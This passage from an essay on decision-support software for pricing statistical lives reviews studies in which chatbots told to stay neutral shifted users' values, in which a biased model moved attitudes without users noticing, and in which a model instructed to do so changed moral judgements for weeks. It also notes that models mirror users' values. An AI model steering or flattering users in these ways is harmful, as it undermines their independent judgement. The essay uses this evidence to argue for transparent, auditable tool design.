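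In one study, 200 American adults each read three real dilemmas, such as whether someone should take a better-paid job in another city when their partner wants to stay. After each dilemma, participants wrote advice and rated how well 19 short descriptions of people's values fitted them. Before responding to the second dilemma, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, 50 with each. The researchers had told the models to help people think and never to recommend anything. The other 50 participants instead read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

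The conversations moved people towards personal goals, such as achievement, and away from social ones, such as caring for others. Compared with the fixed text, the shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to roughly the 64th to 70th percentile. The difference had almost disappeared by the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI.

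Even a shift that fades within minutes can affect a decision, because an official can approve a scheme in that time. All three models moved people in the same direction despite instructions to be neutral. People's opinions of the model didn't predict how far they moved, so a user with average or below-average trust in a tool may still be influenced by it.

The study has limits as a guide to appraisal software. Rahman and colleagues didn't score which course of action people recommended, so the shift in values may not have changed anybody's advice. The participants were also members of the public considering strangers' family problems, whereas an engineer can rely on a budget and official guidance. Even so, the comparison gives designers a reason to prefer a fixed notice, with numbers supplied by ordinary code, to an open conversation about what a life is worth. The fixed text might have had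 effects of its own, but its wording is the same for everybody and an overseer can check it in advance.

Warnings may not be enough when the advice leans one way. Rahman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people wrote about a debate with the help of a model that favoured one side. Their attitudes moved towards that side, most of them didn't notice, and warning them didn't reduce the effect. In another experiment, a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgements did so in five-minute chats. The change lasted two weeks, and people rated the chatbot about as likeable and convincing as a neutral one.

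A general warning that "official values differ" would probably do as little. The junction notice has a better chance because it contains a specific number that the user can check, but this is an untested guess. A tool could go further and withhold its recommendation until the user confirms a figure. This would be a mistake for a transport engineer, because the choice of figure belongs to the department. It makes more sense for a landlord or a charity with no official figure of its own. Even then, a click on "confirm" proves only that the user saw the notice, and a vendor could use it to shift the blame for a bad recommendation without improving the decision.

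A fairly simple trial would help show whether a notice works. Researchers could give several hundred planners the same schemes and randomly assign each planner to see no notice, the short notice or the full table of figures. They would then ask the planners which schemes they would approve and what would change each result. A good notice should help planners recognise that the result for the junction depends on the price used, without making them less willing to approve the guard rails.

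### Picking the figure that suits

A user who sees several official figures can choose the most convenient one. Suppose a third scheme costs $18 million per death prevented. It fails at the transport department's $14.2 million but passes at $21.5 million, the top of the HHS range. An official who wants the scheme can use the higher figure, then reject the junction a week later by using $6.6 million. The county would then pay $18 million to prevent one death but refuse to pay $10 million to prevent another.

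Regulators worry about this too. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew its doubled figure for children partly because the doubling seemed to inflate benefits, even though the Commission applied it to every child and every product. A figure that someone picks for a single scheme looks far more like an attempt to inflate benefits.

Hiding the other figures wouldn't prevent this, because HHS publishes its range online and a determined official will find it. The better protection is for the tool to keep $14.2 million as the default and let only someone with authority over the figure replace it. That person should have to give a written reason and make the change for a whole class of decisions, before the costs of particular schemes are known.

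An auditor can then use the record to look for patterns. Suppose staff replaced the figure in 12 out of 200 appraisals, and all 12 changes turned a failure into a pass. If changes were equally likely to help or hurt a scheme, the chance of all 12 helping would be about 1 in 4,000. The auditor would have good reason to read those 12 explanations closely. Without the record, each change might look like a defensible judgement.

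Language models may also side with the user. Rahman and colleagues cite evidence that the values a model expresses partly mirror those of the person it is talking to. They started every conversation with the same question, which participants could not edit, to keep them from revealing a preference at the start. An appraisal tool can similarly select the figures and calculate the switching value before the model reads what the user wants. A tester could then submit the same junction for an engineer who wants to build it and for one who opposes it, and check that the two notices match word for word.

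### When there is no time to read

A paramedic with a patient who can't breathe shouldn't have to read about disagreements between government departments. The tool also shouldn't put a price on that patient's life, which British and American guidance both rule out. But emergency services follow rules written earlier, when the future patients were statistical lives and not identified people, and those rules can depend on the price put on a life.

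Suppose a county is deciding when its software should send a helicopter instead of a road ambulance. Each flight costs an extra $12,000, paid from taxes rather than the budget for other care, and a spare helicopter is always available. At $14.2 million per death prevented, a flight is worth its cost if it raises the chance of survival by at least 8.5 in 10,000. At $6.6 million, the increase has to be at least 18 in 10,000. The choice of figure therefore matters only for calls where the increase falls between those two levels.

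The system should show this conflict when the county sets the rule. The county's medical director and elected officials can then compare the two cut-offs, estimate how many calls a year fall between them, and choose one in public. During an emergency, the dispatcher sees only the instruction to send the helicopter or the ambulance, but can override it for a medical reason. Afterwards, reviewers can check whether the survival estimates were right for calls near the cut-off. If the county buys a second helicopter or flights become cheaper, it should recalculate the cut-offs.

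A more serious difficulty for the argument is that patients often never see the screen. Under the first premise, the user is the person who matters because the user is answerable. But if the user works for an insurer and the patient bears the consequences, telling only the user may achieve very little. Suppose a private insurer may lawfully refuse treatments above $100,000 per QALY, and a patient needs one that costs $120,000 per QALY. The treatment would pass at the top of ICER's usual range, which is $150,000. The reviewer sees this and refuses anyway. If the insurer tells the patient only that the treatment "did not meet our criteria", the patient can't tell that the refusal depended on a price.

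The insurer should publish its limit before people buy the policy, and a refusal letter should state the limit, the estimated cost per QALY and how to appeal. An independent doctor could then question the estimate of benefit. If the treatment would give this patient 25% more QALYs than the insurer assumed, for the same price, its cost falls to $96,000 per QALY, which is within the insurer's limit.

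Many patients will be too ill to read the letter or argue with it, so a regulator also needs the information. The insurer could report each year how many refusals depended on the choice of figure, without naming anyone, and give the regulator access to a sample of the cases. This could lead the regulator to change the limit, or how the insurer applies it, for later patients, though it would come too late for those who had already gone without treatment.
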